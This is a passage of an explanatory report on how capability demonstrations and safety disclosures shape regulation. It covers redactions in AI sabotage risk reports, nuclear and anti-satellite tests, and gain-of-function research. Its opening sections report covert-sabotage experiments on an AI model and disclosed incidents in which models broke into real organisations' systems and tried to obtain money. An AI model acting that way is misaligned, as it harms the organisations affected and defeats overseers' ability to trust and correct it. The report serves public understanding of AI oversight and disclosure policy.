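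METR has reviewed the redactions in a report on an earlier model. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own to undermine safety research or other important work. Anthropic made five redactions to the report, and attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one could have been published with little harm. METR (2025) had reached a similarly favourable view of the redactions in a pilot version. These reviews are good evidence that Anthropic wasn't using its redactions to hide something terrible about that model.

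Unlike a redaction, an omission doesn't show readers that something is missing. In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors. The sabotage report didn't mention the problem, and the public knows about it only because METR disclosed it. METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave out each thing it had disclosed privately.

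Redactions can also remove details that readers need to assess an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, argues that Opus 4.6 is similar enough to its predecessor for experience with the older model to be a useful guide, but it removes some of the text there to protect intellectual property. When METR considered a similar argument in the sabotage report, it thought the changes in scale and training might be too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance. Readers of the public version could not have made that judgement, because METR had learned about those changes privately.

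METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody will have that reassurance about a model that stays inside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed it had such a model, "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than its best released model and had no planned release.

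The same August report redacted one incident completely. Anthropic had asked a copy of its Mythos 5 model to compare a draft of the report with internal documents and messages. The model's review rated the incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave, and argued that the company could have published a more general account of it. Anthropic called the criticism fair but left the incident out. The model was not an independent auditor of Anthropic, but no outsider had read as much of the internal material. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have asked for an external review but had not.

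A company can also mislead outsiders without hiding anything it knows. In February, Anthropic reported a very low risk that its models would help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It later found that its filters against such help had not run for eleven months on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors tested its models. The company searched the old conversations, found no clearly concerning misuse, and raised its risk rating for February to low. An outside auditor might also have missed the gap, but readers of the February report had no way to find it.

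Frequent redaction for innocent reasons also makes it harder to spot redactions that hide a serious problem. Suppose 20 percent of companies have found a serious problem, and 90 percent of those redact the passage that describes it. If only 10 percent of the other companies redact the corresponding passage, a reader who sees a redaction should put the chance of a serious problem at 69 percent. If half of the others redact it to protect trade secrets, the chance is only 31 percent. Companies without serious problems would therefore benefit from a narrow standard for redactions, as long as their competitors had to follow it too.

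Outside assessors also depend on companies' goodwill. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies couldn't veto the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could remove their own confidential information and withdraw without an announcement. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Such an assessment is much better than none, but a regulator would want to know which company did worst.

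### Does honesty get punished?

Like a trigger rule, a penalty for honest disclosure gives developers a reason to test or report less. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. A follow-up letter from a US House member (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) lists questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether these were the only incidents and how a model had tried to obtain money. The questions are reasonable, but a company that had never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose and would not have received such a letter.

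Disclosure can earn credit too. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic for revealing alarming things it did not have to reveal, and says the August report moderately improved his view of the company. He adds the condition that Anthropic isn't silently omitting the worst, which he cannot check.

A disclosure requirement can give a company reason to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities or to hide what it finds. Suppose that finding a dangerous capability would save the company $20 million in later trouble, but disclosing it would delay a product at a cost of $50 million. If the company must disclose whatever it finds, it does better not to look, even if the test is free. If it has already looked, it gains by hiding the result unless the expected penalty for concealment is more than $50 million. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million if the chance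 of getting caught were 10 percent, or $100 million if it were 50 percent.

There is little direct evidence that AI companies test less for this reason, partly because companies don't announce the tests they decide not to run. The chemical industry provides better evidence on concealment. Since the 1970s, US law has required chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency about evidence of substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered to cap penalties for companies that searched their files for studies they should have submitted, and they handed over thousands. The duty to report had evidently not been enough, and the threat of full penalties had probably discouraged companies from submitting the studies earlier. The offer didn't bring out everything. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties, without admitting liability, over claims that it had withheld evidence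 about a chemical used to make Teflon.

Aviation has a gentler reporting system. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Under a similar rule for AI, regulators would be lenient towards a developer that finds a dangerous capability and reports it quickly, but the developer would still be liable for any harm the system causes.

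California's SB 53, passed in 2025, combines several of these remedies. It requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A model that deceives its developer can count as such an incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to elicit deception. Developers therefore don't create a reporting duty just by testing for deception, but they can also keep some of the most informative results out of incident reports. They may redact their published safety documents, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is far too little by itself to deter the company in the example above.

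The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for such protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Some had also worked under agreements that discouraged former staff from criticising the company. If employees can report safely, concealment is more likely to fail, so smaller penalties can deter it. Confidential reports to a regulator need not spread the capability, and no inspector has to copy the model.

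## What followed nuclear and anti-satellite tests?

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, proposed that the United States show the bomb to the world before using it. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) recommended an explosion "on the desert or a barren island" in front of representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then say that it had chosen not to use this weapon, and would give it up if other countries accepted international control.

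Franck and colleagues didn't think the United States could protect itself for long without an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. Foreign physicists knew the basic science, and the Soviet Union was so large that it must contain some uranium. Having more bombs wouldn't bring safety either, since an enemy that feared falling behind might strike first. Inspectors could ration uranium ore or track every pound mined, but states would accept this only if they trusted one another. Franck and colleagues doubted that anyone would trust a country that built such a weapon in secret and then dropped it without warning.

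They also argued that a demonstration would be a mistake if agreement was unlikely, because even an explosion on an empty island would start an arms race "not later than the morning after". In that case, it would be better to keep quiet and leave rivals guessing whether a bomb would work, unless the government couldn't win support for further research without showing what it had built.

Their advice depends on the chance of an agreement. Let p be the chance that a demonstration leads to one, A the value of the agreement, and R the cost of starting the race early. A demonstration is worthwhile when

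p × A > (1 − p) × R

If an agreement has a value of 100 and an early arms race has a value of -25, a demonstration is worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to an agreement is above 20 percent. Franck and colleagues gave no such figures, but they thought that other countries would want an agreement and that only mistrust would prevent one.

The report went to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, on 12 June, and he asked four senior physicists for their view, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016). Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) answered in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Officials had already worried that a bomb announced in advance might fail to explode, or that Japan might move prisoners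 to the target.

Franck's group wanted a demonstration mainly to make post-war control possible, while the four physicists asked whether it would make Japan surrender. The physicists also considered relations after the war, and recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. They said they had no special competence in politics. On 21 June, a committee advising President Truman agreed with them that the United States should use the bomb without warning, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's research archive. The committee also suggested that Truman mention a new kind of weapon to Stalin, which he did in July without saying that it was atomic.

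### Stalin's response to Hiroshima

Stalin's spies had told him about the bomb long before the first test. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, and officials did nothing with it. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, estimates that the Soviet project employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945 (*David Holloway’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). That May its leaders asked for only about 400 more. Soviet agents then reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July. The Soviet leaders were well informed but felt no urgency, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

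The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a special committee to build a bomb. The order also required him to organise more spying on foreign atomic work. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, including uranium miners in Eastern Europe.

This is strong evidence that a demonstration can have an effect that even accurate secret reports can't. The end of the war in Europe in early May had freed some Soviet resources, but the request for 400 people that month was still modest. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck and colleagues had guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

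Because Hiroshima was an attack on a city, it showed Stalin that the United States was willing to use the bomb as well as able to build it. An explosion on an empty island would have shown him only that it could build one. Stalin might then have responded less urgently, but Holloway thinks he would have wanted his own bomb anyway. Holloway began his research sympathetic to Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who hoped that telling the Soviet Union about the bomb early could lead to cooperation, but ended up unconvinced. Holloway still thinks that telling Stalin plainly might have made later relations less poisonous, though Stalin might also have taken it as a threat.

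### The Baruch Plan and the Bikini tests

In June 1946 the United States offered a version of what Franck's group had wanted. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority control atomic energy and that the United States give up its bombs once the system was working. States that broke the rules would face penalties and could not use a United Nations veto to escape them. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and have all atomic bombs destroyed first, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*.

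The United States was meanwhile preparing to explode two bombs at Bikini. The National Security Archive records that Senator Scott Lucas objected to a "grandiose display of atomic power", and that Truman postponed the first test from May to 1 July because of the talks. James Conant, a senior scientific adviser, argued the opposite, that the Russians were more likely to agree if the United States stayed strong and kept making bombs. The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan on 24 July, the day before the second test.

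Stalin had ordered his own bomb almost a year before the tests, so their timing alone doesn't show that they caused the Baruch Plan to fail. On 21 June, ten days before the first test, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) set out plans to copy both American designs. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, as saying decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. It also describes Soviet diplomats trying to look reasonable while denying the United States any political gain. They even proposed international inspectors in November. In the final vote, ten countries supported the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but it could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

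American tactics may have contributed too. Baruch treated even slight changes to the plan as an outrage, according to *The Inflexibles*, a Time article from the period. Holloway notes that the two governments held no real discussions about the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946. Still, it is hard to see what offer from Baruch would have persuaded Stalin to stop.

The Bikini tests also failed to impress some of their intended audience. The first bomb missed its target by several thousand feet, and reporters watching from 20 miles away treated it as nearly a dud. The second contaminated ships so badly that nobody could safely clean them, but the government kept detailed results secret. The military board that evaluated the tests concluded that the United States needed nuclear superiority and that Congress should let presidents attack countries developing nuclear weapons. The growing hostility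 of the Cold War probably influenced these conclusions as much as the explosions did.

Soviet observers found a use for what they had seen at Bikini. Shortly after the first Soviet test in 1949, Beria asked one of them, the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, whether the explosion had looked like the ones at Bikini.

### Should the United States have postponed the hydrogen bomb?

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission opposed building one. Most of them thought it better for the world not to see "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon" at that time. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested inviting other countries to join a promise not to develop it, and noted that the United States could probably detect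 a test by any country that broke it. Truman decided in January 1950 to continue the work.

The argument returned in 1952, when the first full test was due on 1 November, three days before a presidential election. The State Department had set up a panel on disarmament under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list the other members as Allen Dulles of the CIA, John Dickey, Joseph Johnson and Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war. Bush wanted to postpone the test and ask the Soviet Union to agree that neither side would hold one.

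Bush's proposal avoided the dispute over inspection that had stalled earlier talks. In *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*, johnw explains that the explosions would be too large to hide, so a ban on testing them would need no inspectors. Nobody was likely to rely on such a complicated weapon without testing it, so a test ban would also hold back the weapon itself. But the United States could hardly ask others to refrain once it had held its own test. Bush also thought a president about to leave office shouldn't make the decision for his successor. In 1954 he testified that the test had ruled out the only kind of agreement he thought Russia might have accepted.

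Delaying the test briefly would not have weakened the military much. The device weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected usable weapons to take roughly another 18 months after a successful test. The test could also help the Soviet Union. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that its fallout may have shown Soviet scientists that the fusion fuel had to be strongly compressed. Soviet weapons scientists later said they had failed to extract anything useful from the debris, but they would still have learned from the test that a large fusion explosion was possible.

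Opponents of the delay also had substantial reasons. Talks on atomic control had achieved nothing since 1946, and American soldiers were fighting Soviet allies in Korea. A test ban would not stop laboratory work, so a government could prepare a bomb in secret, break the ban and gain an advantage. The Soviet Union was already working on hydrogen bombs, and the United States might lose months while Soviet physicists continued. At a meeting in October 1952 the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, said officials should put the idea out of their minds and destroy any papers about it.

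The American test went ahead on schedule, with a force of about 10 megatons, equal to 10 million tons of ordinary explosive. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a much smaller bomb that used some fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a fully modern design. Soviet scientists had begun work on the smaller bomb in 1948, so the American test can't have started their programme, but it may have encouraged them to look for a more powerful design.

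McGeorge Bundy, who was the panel's secretary and later advised President Kennedy, thought "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed". In The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. The debate in Washington was so secret that only a few people could take part.

The historian Barton Bernstein subtitled his 1989 study *Crossing the Rubicon* "A Missed Opportunity to Stop the H-Bomb?" He wrote it before the Soviet archives opened, so he could learn from American documents that Truman's advisers refused to try, but not how Stalin would have answered. The United States certainly missed a chance to ask, but it is much less clear that it missed a chance to stop the hydrogen bomb, and Stalin's behaviour in 1946 suggests that it didn't. However, Stalin died in March 1953, so a new American president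 who took up the proposal would soon have been talking to different people.

### Castle Bravo and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States carried out another hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, at Bikini. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands and on 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Lucky Dragon*. The ship's radio operator died that September. The Atomic Energy Commission called the test routine. Chet Holifield, a member of Congress, said the explosion was so far beyond expectations that "you might say it was out of control", according to *Experiment in Annihilation*.

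Castle Bravo was both a test and an incident, because the planned explosion unintentionally poisoned people. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, reacted quickly, calling on 2 April for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. In Japan, more than 30 million people signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

The 1952 test was already two thirds as powerful, but it caused no comparable public demand for a test ban. The comparison is imperfect because the government revealed little about the 1952 test. But the Soviet leader Georgy Malenkov announced in August 1953 that his country had the hydrogen bomb too, and this did not produce a large campaign either. The visible harm therefore seems to have moved the public more than the capability did.

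Governments were slower to respond. In 1954 the US National Security Council considered and rejected a pause in testing. That October a British official suggested, for propaganda purposes, offering the Soviet Union a pause it was sure to refuse. Public fear of fallout kept growing and, according to another National Security Archive history, gave rise to influential protest movements around the world. Adlai Stevenson called for a test ban during his 1956 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower was interested in stopping tests, but his advisers were divided. A US government study completed in 2001 gave the public's fears some support, tentatively concluding that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

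The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and announced the following month that it would explode a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. It did so three days after the United Nations General Assembly appealed to it not to. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any earlier year.

The three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, more than nine years after Castle Bravo. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty created no inspectorate and set no penalties, but a party could detect most violations with its own instruments and could withdraw on three months' notice. The main means of enforcement was the threat of renewed testing. These terms put the treaty on the fourth step of the outcome scale. The three countries complied,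 with occasional disputes over radioactive leaks.

By 1963, people had feared fallout for years, so other factors must help explain why the test ban treaty was signed then. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and both were worried about China getting the bomb. The treaty also avoided a dispute over inspection by leaving underground tests legal. Small underground explosions can look like earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union. It asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three.

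That choice also suggests what governments thought they could give up. The treaty stopped most of the fallout, which had upset voters, but let the superpowers continue developing weapons. The United States held more underground tests after the treaty than it had held tests of any kind before it. If fear of the hydrogen bomb itself had been decisive, the treaty would probably have limited hydrogen bombs.

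### India's test and the nuclear suppliers

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful experiment. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it. The test showed for the first time that a developing country could turn civilian nuclear aid into a bomb.

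Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days. The following year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. By September 1977 a larger group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had agreed on guidelines for nuclear exports. The guidelines are voluntary, which puts them on the third step, but members apply them through national laws that can bind companies. In 1978 the United States passed an act tightening its own conditions for nuclear exports.

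India's test probably had much more influence on these rules than the Bikini tests had on the Baruch Plan. The suppliers were few and didn't need India's consent, since they could stop selling. The test had also shown which route to a bomb the rules had to block, and Canada said at the time that it was acting because of the test. Another committee of exporters had already done much of the work. It had been drafting a list of sensitive equipment since 1971 and published it less than four months after the explosion. The suppliers had other worries, including planned French and West German sales of plants that could make material for bombs, so they might eventually have agreed on stricter rules even without the test.

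India's test also encouraged Pakistan's bomb programme, which had already begun in 1972, after Pakistan lost a war with India. After the test, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, offered his services to his government. He later helped Pakistan to enrich uranium and sold the technology to other countries. India's test had led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's main restriction, but in 2008 the group exempted India from it, even though India had by then tested more bombs and still hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

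### Destroying satellites

Four countries have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile launched from Earth this century. In January 2007 China hit an old weather satellite about 860 kilometres up. It gave no warning and took nearly two weeks to confirm the test. The impact left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, and many will stay in orbit for decades.

The United States had already destroyed a satellite in 1985, so the Chinese test showed that China could do it too. In June 2007 a United Nations committee endorsed voluntary guidelines that discouraged countries from deliberately creating long-lived debris. Experts had drafted the guidelines before the test, so the test cannot have prompted them, though it may have made them seem more urgent.

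In February 2008 the United States shot down a failed spy satellite about 250 kilometres up. It announced the plan in advance and said the aim was to prevent toxic fuel from reaching the ground. Critics suspected a demonstration in response to China. The interception showed that an American missile designed to shoot down other missiles could also hit a satellite. Nearly all the debris fell back within months. Russia and China had formally proposed a treaty against weapons in space a week before the interception, so it can't have prompted their proposal. The United States rejected the proposed treaty.

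India destroyed one of its own satellites in March 2019, at an altitude of nearly 300 kilometres. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the success on television and said India had become a space power. The head of NASA complained about the debris, but no new rule followed.

On 15 November 2021 Russia hit a satellite about 480 kilometres up and created more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft. Five months later the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth, and asked other countries to do the same. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly supported the idea by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. By late 2023 more than 35 countries had made the pledge, but most of them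 had no such weapon.

The Russian test clearly influenced the American pledge, since the announcement cited the test and its debris. But the United States gave up little by making the pledge, because it had already shown that it could hit a satellite. China and Russia complained that the pledge left countries free to develop, keep and use such weapons. Like the 1963 treaty, it restricts a dangerous way of testing but not the capability itself.

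The pledges had not become a treaty by 2026. A General Assembly resolution can't bind states on this subject, and a later American president could withdraw the American pledge without anyone's consent. A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space has a mandate until 2028, but any treaty would need the support of countries that reject the American approach.

The Chinese test did not have a greater effect on governments than the Russian one, even though it made more debris and the pieces last longer, so debris alone does not explain how governments responded. By 2021 many more companies and countries had satellites to lose, and the Russian test put a crew in immediate danger. The earlier tests may also have prepared governments to respond, which would fit Kingdon's account of how problems reach the agenda.

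### A ban that came before use

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army was known to have used such a weapon in war. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, and took effect in July 1998.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding laser weapons in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991, the International Committee of the Red Cross held expert meetings on what lasers could do to the eye and how victims would live afterwards. The experts didn't need evidence from combat, because doctors already knew about laser accidents. In 1995, Human Rights Watch published details of American laser weapons programmes, and a Chinese company offered for sale a laser that could injure eyes at a distance. Advertising the laser to arms buyers was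 a kind of demonstration, but it came nine years after the campaign began.

The ban was also easy for militaries to accept. They had other ways to disable soldiers, and the protocol allows lasers for measuring distance and guiding weapons, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. The Pentagon dropped its opposition shortly before the conference and then cancelled a portable laser that could have damaged eyes. The protocol has no inspectors, and it bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers but doesn't explicitly ban their development. Militaries might have resisted even these limited restrictions if they had badly wanted the weapons.

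The ban shows that people can sometimes agree on a rule without a staged demonstration or a disaster. It helped that the harm was easy to imagine, that experts had spent years describing it, and that a conference was already due to review the treaty. A danger that specialists dispute, or a weapon that states consider vital, would be harder to ban this way.

The table below gives the highest step each case reached on the outcome scale. The times run from the event to the outcome.

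| Event | What it showed, and to whom | Highest step and time taken | Other causes and effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945, and Bikini, 1946 | A working atomic bomb, to the world | International: proposal, 10 months after Hiroshima. US law: enforced rule, within a year | Soviet crash programme after two weeks; Stalin wanted a bomb anyway |
| First hydrogen bomb, 1952 | A large fusion explosion, to US officials and foreign scientists | Attention, mostly among officials | Soviet work had begun earlier; nobody asked Moscow about a ban |
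| Castle Bravo, 1954 | A more powerful bomb than expected, and its fallout, to the world | Binding rule, 9 years | Cuban missile crisis, fear of a Chinese bomb, agreement to leave out underground tests |
| India, 1974 | A bomb made with civilian aid, to suppliers and neighbours | International: voluntary commitment, 3 years. National export laws: binding rule, from 4 years | Export list already in preparation; encouraged Pakistan |
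| China, 2007 | A missile that could destroy satellites, to rival states | Voluntary commitment, 5 months | Experts had drafted the debris guidelines before the test |
| United States, 2008 | A missile defence system that could hit a satellite, to the world | Attention | Stated aim was safety; little lasting debris |
| India, 2019 | India's ability to destroy a satellite, to voters and rivals | Attention | Little lasting debris |
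| Russia, 2021 | Russia's ability to destroy a satellite, to rival states | Voluntary commitment, 5 months | More satellites at risk; pledge cost the United States little |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No staged demonstration; medical evidence and weapons on sale | Binding rule, in force 12 years after Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue | Limited military value; treaty review already due |

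## What followed demonstrations in biology and computer security?

Only states had the resources to conduct nuclear and satellite tests. In biology and computer security, a few people with ordinary equipment can demonstrate a dangerous capability, and a published account may let other small groups repeat it. Governments therefore have to consider what researchers publish as well as which experiments they do.

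### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person, and some virologists doubted it ever would. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a substitute for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had paid for both studies. The researchers wanted to show that H5N1 could cause a pandemic and to tell health agencies which mutations to watch for.

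The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the papers before publication. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that in December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out important details and that only selected scientists receive them. The advice was not binding, but *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. They extended the pause to give governments time to write guidelines, and it lasted a year.

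On 29 March 2012 the US government published a policy that required its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The next day the NSABB reversed its advice. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's.

By then, Fouchier had explained to the board that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, and other experts had said the details could help countries spot dangerous strains. Officials had also found no practical way to share the details with only some scientists. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

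The H5N1 experiments probably caused the 2012 policy. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies had listed seven kinds of experiment that needed review, and in 2007 the NSABB had proposed a system for reviewing them, but the government had not adopted it. Scientists had reconstructed the 1918 flu virus in 2005 without much consequence. In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Wain-Hobson recalls that this "blew over", whereas journalists took up the H5N1 work and the public followed. The proposal had stalled for about five years but advanced within months of the controversy, as Kingdon's theory would predict when specialists have a draft ready.

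### What accidents and a pandemic added

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious, citing recent accidents at federal laboratories. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had potentially exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and disclosed that in March it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers had also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus.

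None of these accidents happened in a gain-of-function experiment. They explain why the government acted in 2014, but the ferret experiments better explain why it stopped this research in particular instead of only improving its handling of anthrax. In July, critics of those experiments, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, had used the accidents to argue for limits on making viruses more contagious.

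The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review risky proposals one at a time. The health department reviewed only three projects in the next five years and approved further work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

COVID-19 made many more people suspicious of such research, although scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy that combined the existing reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that this policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

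Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It claims that COVID-19 "revealed the risk of such practices" and doesn't mention the ferret experiments. NIH gave institutions until the end of June to identify affected projects, according to Elliott (2025). 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions, says the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

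Officials had 120 days to write the new policy, but took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more contagious or recreating an extinct one. An independent board must review borderline projects. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

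This policy is binding for anyone who takes federal money. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the planned start, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly agencies will enforce it. The policy states that stopping privately funded work will take a new law. Even people who wanted stricter control have doubts about the wording. The report on 虎嗅网 quotes Lipsitch as saying that it is very uncertain how the policy will work in practice, and that it could turn out too lax or too strict. Scientists also complained that they can't easily tell in advance which experiments would break the rules.

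The bird flu experiments clearly influenced the 2026 ban. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points out that the seven outcomes it lists are almost the same as those in the policy of March 2012, and that most of them date back to the National Academies' report of 2004. The new policy extends the list to all pathogens and replaces most reviews with a prohibition. But the experiments had been public for almost 15 years by then, so they can't explain the timing. Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, thinks that concern rose sharply with COVID-19 but that little changed in the United States until new people took over at NIH in 2025.

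The gain-of-function experiments gave critics specific research to oppose and the government a list of research to oversee. The laboratory accidents seem to have led to the 2014 pause, and the pandemic and a change of president to the ban. The ban was the strictest of these rules, and the pandemic that preceded it may have had nothing to do with gain-of-function research.

### Recreating horsepox

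In *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments* (2018), Noyce, Lederman and Evans reported making live horsepox virus from mail-order DNA. The project cost about $100,000. Horsepox isn't known to be dangerous to people, and scientists believed it was extinct in nature. But it is closely related to smallpox, which killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century and now officially exists in only two laboratories.

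David Evans, who led the work at the University of Alberta, argued that the years-long debate over whether anyone could recreate smallpox this way would continue until somebody made a similar virus, and that governments could then plan for the danger. His team also hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and the company that funded the work wanted to sell one.

Critics such as the biosecurity specialists Gregory Koblentz and Tom Inglesby replied that experts already believed it was possible. Another team had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. They argued that the new paper mostly made the work easier to repeat, and that the world already had a safer smallpox vaccine. In Bostrom's terms, the idea was no longer secret, so publication mainly spread the data.

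The critics have the stronger case, because it is hard to find a law that changed as a result. Evans had told a World Health Organization committee about the experiment in 2016, well before he published, so the people most likely to act on it didn't need the paper. The American ban on funding the recreation of extinct pathogens isn't evidence that he succeeded either, because the 2012 list already included the same item. It also would not have stopped privately funded work in Canada.

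### Who checks orders for DNA?

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from companies, which can compare each order with the genes of dangerous pathogens before filling it. In 2006 journalists at *The Guardian* tested this screening by ordering a piece of smallpox DNA to a home address. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* says the resulting controversy may have helped persuade governments and companies to act, though biologists were already discussing the problem. The US government issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010.

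The guidance left large gaps. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Kevin Esvelt, reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and that 36 had sent them. The sales broke no law, and the fragments were harmless separately. But the test showed how suppliers respond to real orders, which a review of their written procedures could not have shown.

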